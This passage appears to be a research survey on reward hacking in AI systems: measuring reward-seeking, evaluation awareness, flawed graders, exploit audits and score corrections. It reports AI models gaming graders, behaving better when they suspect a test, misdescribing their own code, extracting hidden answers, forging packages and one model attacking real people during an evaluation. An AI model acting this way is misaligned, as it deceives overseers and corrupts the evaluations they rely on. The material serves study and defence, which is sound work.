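The models in these experiments date from 2025. The closest figures for current models come from a different benchmark, which uses honeypots (environments with a deliberately tempting shortcut). *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Fable 5.2's rate may be lower partly because it recognised the test.

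### Whose wishes the model follows

A model can do what its users want either because they want it or because it expects a grader to reward it. As long as graders reward what users want, both motives produce the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second one reward-seeking. They measure it by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

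Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe it or may guess that it is being tested. When the researchers tried this on GPT-5.5, it recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They therefore fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treat the belief they want it to hold as fact. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, so that the model can't simply imitate those responses.

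The measurement needs two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and that users prefer the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of attempts that contain f, then

gap = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version changed beliefs about one party at a time and failed, because models assumed that the others would want the same thing. Setting the two parties against each other removes that explanation.

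The researchers checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They trained one copy to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and leadership, though the strength of the trend varied. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat or changed much less, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents.

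The clearest example involves honesty. The model promises a supervisor something and then finds that it can complete the task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when grader rewards completion | Promise broken when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was therefore honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The comparison has only two checkpoints. On the early one, both sets of documents made the model much more honest than before, probably because all the documents discuss promises. The difference between the two copies is more informative than either rate alone.

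Reward hacking seems to be correlated with this tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers had not trained the exploiting version themselves, which makes it a fairer test of the method.

The test can be run without knowing which loophole a model used, but it doesn't identify the loophole or measure how much of a score is genuine. A model can also exploit a loophole out of habit, without any representation of a grader, just as the CoinRun agent went right without pursuing the coin. Such a model might show no gap. The test is more useful for deciding whether a run needs investigation and where to begin. If the gap only grows during training, a team with 100 saved checkpoints could use binary search to find the one where it passed a chosen threshold,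 testing only seven of them. Each test requires two fine-tuning runs on about 20 million tokens, so it is practical for the developer but not for outsiders who can't fine-tune the model.

### Audits that miss the exploiting

Before release, developers also run general audits, in which the model faces many situations and a judge rates its behaviour. A model that has learned to exploit its graders can still look normal in these audits. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about possible exploits and trained it in real coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to exploit the scoring and also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage code. After standard safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved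 in agentic tasks, where it used tools over many steps.

In a later Anthropic experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), researchers trained a model in 80 exploitable environments, and its overall score in an automated audit improved slightly. An average can improve even when one behaviour gets much worse. For example, if an audit rates 20 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, and 19 improve by 0.2 points while exploiting gets worse by 3 points, the average still rises by 0.04. Publishing the ratings separately would reveal the change, provided the audit includes situations where the model can exploit something.

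The chat tests in the 2025 study covered the wrong situations, so running more of them would not have helped. The 2026 result shows that what a model learned in training may not show up in an overall score. An audit for reward hacking should therefore use the kind of task on which the model was trained, with a grader visible to the model, and report the result separately. Højmark and colleagues likewise define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might reason about graders when it edits software but never in conversation.

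### Models that suspect a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere, and that assumption has become less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

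Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so the more useful figure is the difference in behaviour. peralice measured it by adding one sentence to a honeypot task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, told of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

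The sentence hardly affected the older model but cut the newer one's rate by four fifths. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence is also far more obvious than the clues in a normal test. But Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test under the original prompt too, in which case its rate on a task it took to be real would be higher than 34 percent.

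Anthropic has looked inside its models for the same effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reviews the published results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, this awareness made those choices better or worse, so nobody can adjust the audit's results for it. Running the same tasks with and without clues, as peralice did, would provide an estimate.

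Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model says it thought the situation was unreal. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whether or not the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because an honest model and a cautious exploiter would both behave well.

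Fable 5.2's low rate on the honeypots needed checking for another reason. When the benchmark's grader flagged some of the model's attempts, peralice first took the flags for false alarms because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the code contained materially different numbers from the ones the model had described.

peralice then tried a task that nobody had designed as a trap. It came from TerminalBench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of command-line work, and had exploitable flaws in its scoring. Fable 5.2 exploited them. Overall, peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, despite taking the honeypots' shortcuts a third as often. Accidental flaws may therefore make better tests than planted ones, since they give the model less reason to suspect anything. To use them, a team first has to find out which of its tasks are flawed.

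## Audits of training tasks: how many accept wrong answers

A team can look for flawed tasks before training by writing a deliberately wrong solution, such as the hard-coded repair of the Django bug, and running the grader on it. If the solution passes, the grader would reward the same answer in training.

### Writing wrong answers on purpose

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses a language model to write wrong solutions for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model receives the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the correct repair, which it must not copy. It proposes up to three patches (changes to the code) that should pass the tests without fixing the bug, and the benchmark's grader runs the ones it is most confident about.

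In the paper's first version, from June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 got a patch past the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6 percent. It also succeeded on 4 of 16 usable tasks, or 25 percent, from R2E-Gym, a public set of training tasks. Later versions lowered the first figure to 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent, because on three of the 14 the only patches that passed were the correct repair or trivially different from it. The model had been asked for wrong answers, but this can easily happen when the shortest way to pass the tests is to fix the bug. Rajan now checks for it by running each passing patch and the correct repair on the same 6 to 12 inputs and comparing the results. Two of the four R2E-Gym tasks may have the same problem.

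The result also depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch behaving differently from the correct repair | Tasks where the difference shows on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 58% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the 30 lines | 32% | 10% |

Over its three runs, Sonnet 5.5 found a weakness in 35 of the 49 tasks at least once. No single figure is therefore the true share of weak tasks, and Rajan recommends naming the attacker along with the rate. The last column is the more cautious measure, because a patch can differ from the original repair and still be a valid fix. The sample is also small and not random. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from only two of its 12 software projects, and dropped one that didn't run properly. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 49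 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13 to 36 percent.

A larger audit found a somewhat lower rate on different tasks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code. The models found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 percent. A model judged which passes were exploits, and a manual check of 49 of these tasks found no mistakes.

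### What the score gap can prove

Rajan also used 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to test whether real models score higher on the weak tasks. In the June version, the submissions passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than unflagged tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happened to be easier for some unrelated reason, nearly every model would do better on them. Rajan therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty, and about 8 percent of them had a gap at least as large. With only the 11 confirmed tasks, the gap shrinks to 7.6 points, and a quarter of the random sets matched it.

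The tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit have a much larger gap of 28.6 points, and at most one random set in 2,000 reached it. But some tasks are nearly impossible to pass, such as the pylint task whose tests call a function that the bug report doesn't mention. The attacker can't pass those either, so they count as safe and lower the safe group's average score. The gap would therefore appear even if no submission had exploited anything.

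To allow for this, Rajan drew random sets that also matched on whether the attacker could pass each task. Of these sets, 9 percent did as well as the exploitable tasks. Combining the attacker's three runs lowered this to 1.4 percent, so the effect is probably real but modest. Even a real effect wouldn't show that the models were exploiting the tests, because weak tests also pass honest but incomplete repairs.

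### Graders that reject right answers

OpenAI's audits mostly found the opposite defect, tests that reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, and in 18.8 percent they checked for things the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task cover three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, but the description mentions only one of them.

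OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the audit was likely to find graders that are too strict and would rarely include tasks that accept wrong answers. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 percent of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the rest.

In its July audit, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken. The best model already passed 80.3 percent of all tasks. If 30 percent are broken, it must have passed at least a third of those. The agents judged tests that barely check the requested feature to be the main problem in only 4.1 percent of the benchmark,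 and the engineers in 9.4 percent.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks. They classified 403 as having defects that make correct solutions fail, only 56 as having tests that were too weak or instructions that gave away part of the answer, and 21 as neither. More than half of the 403 had technical faults in the grading setup, such as running unrelated tests that could crash.

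These counts probably understate how many graders accept wrong answers, because people have a reason to check a test when it rejects a good solution, but few check it when a solution passes.

### How each error distorts training

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the pylint task. Four fix the problem correctly, but only one happens to use the function name that the tests require. With GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other three correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the four incorrect ones. OpenAI saw signs that GPT-5.2 remembered such details when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning used knowledge of Django's release notes to supply a parameter that the task never explicitly required.

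A grader that is too strict can also encourage exploiting. When it rejects correct solutions, an exploit may be the only attempt that gets rewarded, and GRPO reinforces a lone success most strongly.

A grader that accepts too much rewards wrong answers, and a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out. The collapse from rewarding the keyword "python" is an extreme case. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), some other errors of this kind only made the model stop improving too early. When the keyword earned the reward only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

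Both kinds of error can make a flawed task look merely hard or easy. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be flawed than tasks it usually solved. The team built a judging agent to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. The agent was better at recognising unclear instructions (an F1 of about 91 percent) than mismatched tests (81 percent). Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

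### How often wrong answers earn a reward

A task may accept a wrong answer that models rarely give, so Rajan also examined the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept these attempts because they passed the tests. Of the 873 that Rajan could check, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the correct repair on a case the task described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The corresponding figures were 5.4 percent for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3 percent for a set from Nvidia. No human labelled these cases, and two reviewing models disagreed about many of them.

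The share of passes found to be wrong depends heavily on what counts as wrong. *TestJack* (2026) generates new tests for each passing attempt and rejected 34.4 percent of 4,487 passes on five benchmarks. On one of these, DeepSWE, it rejected 43.5 percent, while Rajan confirmed 12 wrong passes out of 1,344, or 0.9 percent. But before the review, 542 of Rajan's 1,344 passes, or 40 percent, had differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from how much proof each method requires, although the two studies also used different models and attempts. Such choices also affect corrected scores, such as the drop from 78.8 to 62.2 percent that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-ABS* for the top system on SWE-bench Verified.

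### Why checking gets harder

*The Verification Horizon* argues that, for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, the reverse of the usual case. People often can't say everything they want from a program until they see one that does something else, so any grader captures only part of their intention. Training then pushes the model to exploit whatever the grader leaves out.

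The Qwen team wants graders that are practical to run during training, faithful to what the user wants, and hard for a model to exploit. Most existing graders have only two of these properties. Unit tests are practical to run and fairly hard to exploit, but they check too little. Models used as judges are also practical to run and check more, but they are easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit but too slow. The team concludes that no fixed grader can remain effective as models improve.

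The team analyzed the shortcuts that remained in its own training runs after it had removed later project history from the environments and switched off network access where tasks didn't need it. The model passed 60 percent of attempts overall, but only 41 percent of those in which it tampered with the grading setup. It passed 72 percent of those in which it retrieved a solution, which made up only 4.3 percent of all attempts. The team takes this as a sign that the built-in loopholes had lost much of their value and that active searching was now the harder problem. That is plausible, but the model may tamper mostly on tasks it can't solve, in which case the low pass rate is weak evidence of whether tampering helps.

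The team next trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious shortcuts:

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone looking only at the last row would choose the model trained without the monitor, even though its clean-pass rate was 20 points lower. But the same monitor was also used to classify passes as clean, and the monitored model had trained against it, so that model's clean-pass rate may include exploits the monitor missed. The team tried to reduce this problem by regularly reviewing new attempts and adding any new shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

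Repairing graders is difficult too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct repair. The June version reported that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired, based on a judging model's verdicts. When Rajan ran the new tests, only one of the seven exploitable tasks that the judging model had marked as repaired was actually repaired.

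Still, the claim that no fixed grader can last is stronger than the evidence supports. An attacking agent given an hour per task found no exploit on 61 scientific tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science. Rajan then tested 40 of the benchmark's graders with corrupted copies of the correct results, and five accepted values that were clearly wrong. The attacker had missed these weaknesses, but a stronger attacker might find them.

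### How much of the delay an audit can remove

A loophole that a team closes before training causes no delay. Finding candidate loopholes is cheap, and Rajan's first set of attacks cost $1.43. Deciding what to do about them takes longer. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review 200 flagged tasks, which took 404 hours in total, or about two hours per task. At that rate, reviewing the flagged tasks in a training set of 10,000 would take about 5,500 hours, although a team could discard them instead.

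Even after those repairs, Sonnet 5.5 got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the benchmark. Zhong, Segal and colleagues tried automatic repair, in which one model attacks a grader, another patches it, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. With Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, the repairs reduced the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate from 39 to 17 percent on 77 command-line tasks. When Pro had descriptions of known exploits, its success rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. On KernelBench, where every task shares the same grading code, the method cut both rates to zero.

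An incomplete audit may delay exploiting only briefly if the remaining loophole is in code that many tasks share. Suppose the audit cuts the starting frequency of exploits from 1 to 0.1 percent of attempts. With the growth rate of 0.1 per step used earlier, exploiting reaches half of all attempts 23 steps later than it would have without the audit. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would have completed those 23 steps in less than half an hour. A loophole confined to a few tasks is less dangerous, because exploiting can't spread beyond them unless the model learns a more general trick.

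Some defects also stay hidden until a capable model attempts the task. Dan and colleagues first had an agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and correct repair, which produced 161 flags. They then ran strong agents on every task and investigated the failures, which revealed problems in another 39. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about exploits: a weakness that didn't matter when the benchmark was new can become exploitable later. For example, after Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a few agents forged software packages they could no longer download, and the original grading setup accepted the results. A single audit before training would probably miss such behaviour, so it makes sense to repeat the audit with later checkpoints trying to exploit the tasks.

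An audit can also speed up diagnosis if a team keeps the weak tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would reward such solutions during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The prediction also held up in two other small models. Someone investigating a suspicious rise in the score could therefore start by reading attempts at the tasks with the highest counts.

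## Score corrections: how much of a result survives when exploits are removed

When a team finds that a model exploited some tasks, it can correct the score by counting the suspect attempts as failures, or it can close the loophole and test the model again. The two methods can give very different results. In the study by Jain of Cursor, a score of 87.1 percent falls to about 32 percent if the suspect attempts count as failures, but only to 73 percent when the model is retested with the loophole closed.

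### Looking up the fix

Jain tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Developers had long since published fixes for the bugs in these tasks, and the agent could use the internet and the project's history. An auditing model then read every attempt, without being shown which ones had passed, and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. It classified the fix as retrieved in 63 percent of the successful attempts. The agent mostly found the fix on the public web, and used the project's history in 9 percent of all attempts.

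Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0 percent. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. For Opus 4.8, the figures imply:

passes with a retrieved fix = 0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 54.9 points

other passes = 87.1 − 54.9 ≈ 32.2 points

passes lost in the second run = 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1 points

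If the model had needed the published fix every time it used one, it would have scored about 32 percent in the second run. Instead, it apparently solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up (41 of 55 points), assuming that the tasks it failed the first time stayed unsolved. Even if it solved all of those failed tasks in the second run, it must have solved at least half of the ones whose fixes it had looked up.

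Using an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Opus 4.8 may have looked up fixes because that was quicker, as many engineers would.

Jain doesn't give the auditor's error rates, so the verdicts are one source of uncertainty, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the true share of retrieved fixes were 50 percent instead of 63, about two thirds of those passes would still have survived.

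The 73 percent is also an imperfect measure of skill. It may be too high, because a model can remember a published fix without looking it up, and Cursor describes its network block as a best-effort control. It may also be too low, because the block stops an agent from reading ordinary documentation. Part of the 14-point drop may come from the benchmark's overly strict tests, which a model can sometimes pass only by copying details of the original fix. Agents also used exploits more when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

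Even when most of the skill is real, the inflated part can distort comparisons between models. Jain also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages:

| Model, at the highest effort listed | Open access | Closed access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
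| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 scores 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but only 6.0 points higher with closed access, so about 60 percent of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 are practically tied with open access and 3.6 points apart with closed access.

### Three ways to count a cheat

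An evaluator who has only the original attempts must decide how to count the ones that cheated. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

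METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. Because a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, METR can fit a curve to the results and read off the point where it crosses 50 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that point depends almost entirely on how cheating counts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
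|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks without cheating. Cursor's second run shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model could have solved all of the tasks. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

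An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 16 hours, and it solves four, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent without those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Suppose also that the odds of success halve whenever tasks become four times as long. Then:

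time horizon = 16 × (success rate / failure rate)²

This gives 7, 28 and 87 hours. Three disputed attempts can change the result twelvefold because success falls slowly with length, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50 percent point a long way.

METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. The interval for the estimate that leaves out cheating attempts runs to 11,400 hours because leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. An undetected cheat counts as a success in all three calculations, so even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, could be too high.

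METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research tasks. That conclusion seems sensible, but it is a judgment about the model rather than a corrected score. Rerunning the affected tasks with their loopholes closed would narrow the range, as it did for Cursor.

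### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can also rise without an exploit, even when the rewards teach it nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO using random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.6 points, according to a summary by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu.

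A random reward has no loophole, since nothing the model writes affects its chance of being rewarded. A monitor would find no cheating, and the extra answers really are correct. If the random-reward run serves as a control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points, or about a quarter, came from the rewards being right. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up, which they may not.)

One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math began to make more use of a method it already used often, which is to reason by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers using this method from about 65 to over 90 percent, and that accuracy rose along with it.

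Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random increases would therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected instead that the model had seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2 percent correctly. A model can't reliably solve problems with the ends missing unless it has seen them before,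 so this is good evidence of memorisation.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have trained on. When they used these problems for training, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability.

They also found that the starting score had been too low. The usual chat formatting lowers this base model's score considerably, and much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format. Without the formatting, the untrained model did about as well as the trained one. Chandak and colleagues make a similar objection to several papers of this kind. They argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a good prompt, which requires no training.

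*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), one of the replies, supports the memorisation account and identifies network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model had newly learned to solve, so the method partly assumes its conclusion.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping account. They calculate that clipping is too weak to be a useful learning signal, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models, which are not known to have memorised MATH-500 to nearly the same extent. In their account, random rewards do harm by reinforcing wrong answers, and a stronger model suffers less because it gives fewer wrong answers.

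The most recent reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used newly generated problems to compare two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One was from the end of general pre-training, and the other was from slightly later, after some training on curated, task-focused data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference.

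In another experiment, researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so training must have brought out an ability it already had.

The best runs make this effect look more dependable than it is. In one set of runs, the later checkpoint started at 13.5 percent and once reached 80 percent, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. Picking out the successful run also requires knowing the right answers. Still, average gains on fresh problems are hard to explain by memorisation alone.

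Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They note that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition, and warn that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. A team that wants to know what its model learned from the grader could train a second copy with random rewards and test both on new problems. Mao and colleagues' results suggest repeating the random-reward run several times, because a single run could give almost any result.

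### Do abler models exploit more?

A more capable model can solve more tasks without loopholes, but it is also better at finding them. Whether it uses one depends on its training and instructions. Studies disagree about the overall trend largely because they measure different ones of these factors.

Cursor's results seem to show clearly that exploiting increased with ability in at least one model family, Opus. The drop in score grew with each new version of Opus, and for Opus 4.8 it was largest at the two highest effort settings. The drop did not grow between versions of the GPT models. Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, although its closed-access score was not the highest.

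Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that could all be solved honestly. The agents could also take shortcuts, such as reading files that contained answers or skipping required steps. Each task also came in a harder version with the same shortcuts. These are six of the models:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
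|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two most successful models, Opus 4.5 and o3, solved almost the same share of tasks but had very different exploit rates. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate was about 0.26, which could easily be chance in such a small group.

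The type of training predicts exploiting better. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero was trained directly from it with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times higher than V3's. Thaman calls this an association because the two models' training also differed in other ways. Each model was tested on only 40 task instances, so small differences between models mean little.

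Harder tasks led to more exploiting in every model, including those that never exploited the standard versions. This agrees with the training experiments, where exploiting began earlier on hard tasks. It also means that exploiting depends on a model's ability relative to the task, so a stronger model may exploit less on an old benchmark but just as much on a new one that is hard for it.

In Thaman's study, closing the shortcuts cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Cursor also found that much of the score remains when exploits are removed, but Thaman's result is weaker evidence for this. Thaman's grader recomputed the results outside the agent's environment, so most faked results had never counted as successes.

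SpecBench seems to show the opposite trend to Cursor's. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an entire operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while held-out tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The measure of exploiting is

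gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

This measure counts honest failure as exploiting. A weak model that builds every feature in good faith but can't make them work together has a large gap, so we would expect stronger models to have smaller gaps even if no model cheated. Some agents clearly did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, but the gap alone can't distinguish that from an unfinished program. The gap is more useful as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate the result. In the worst tenth of runs, the overstatement grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only part of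 the variation. Giving agents more steps to improve their code did not reliably reduce the overstatement.

A low exploit rate in a weak model may just mean that the model failed to find the loophole. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with an exploit rate of 8 percent, compared with 45 to 50 percent for base models with 7 or 8 billion. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game at six levels of difficulty. Two of the five models used the solution in every attempt when it was easiest to find, and never at any harder level.

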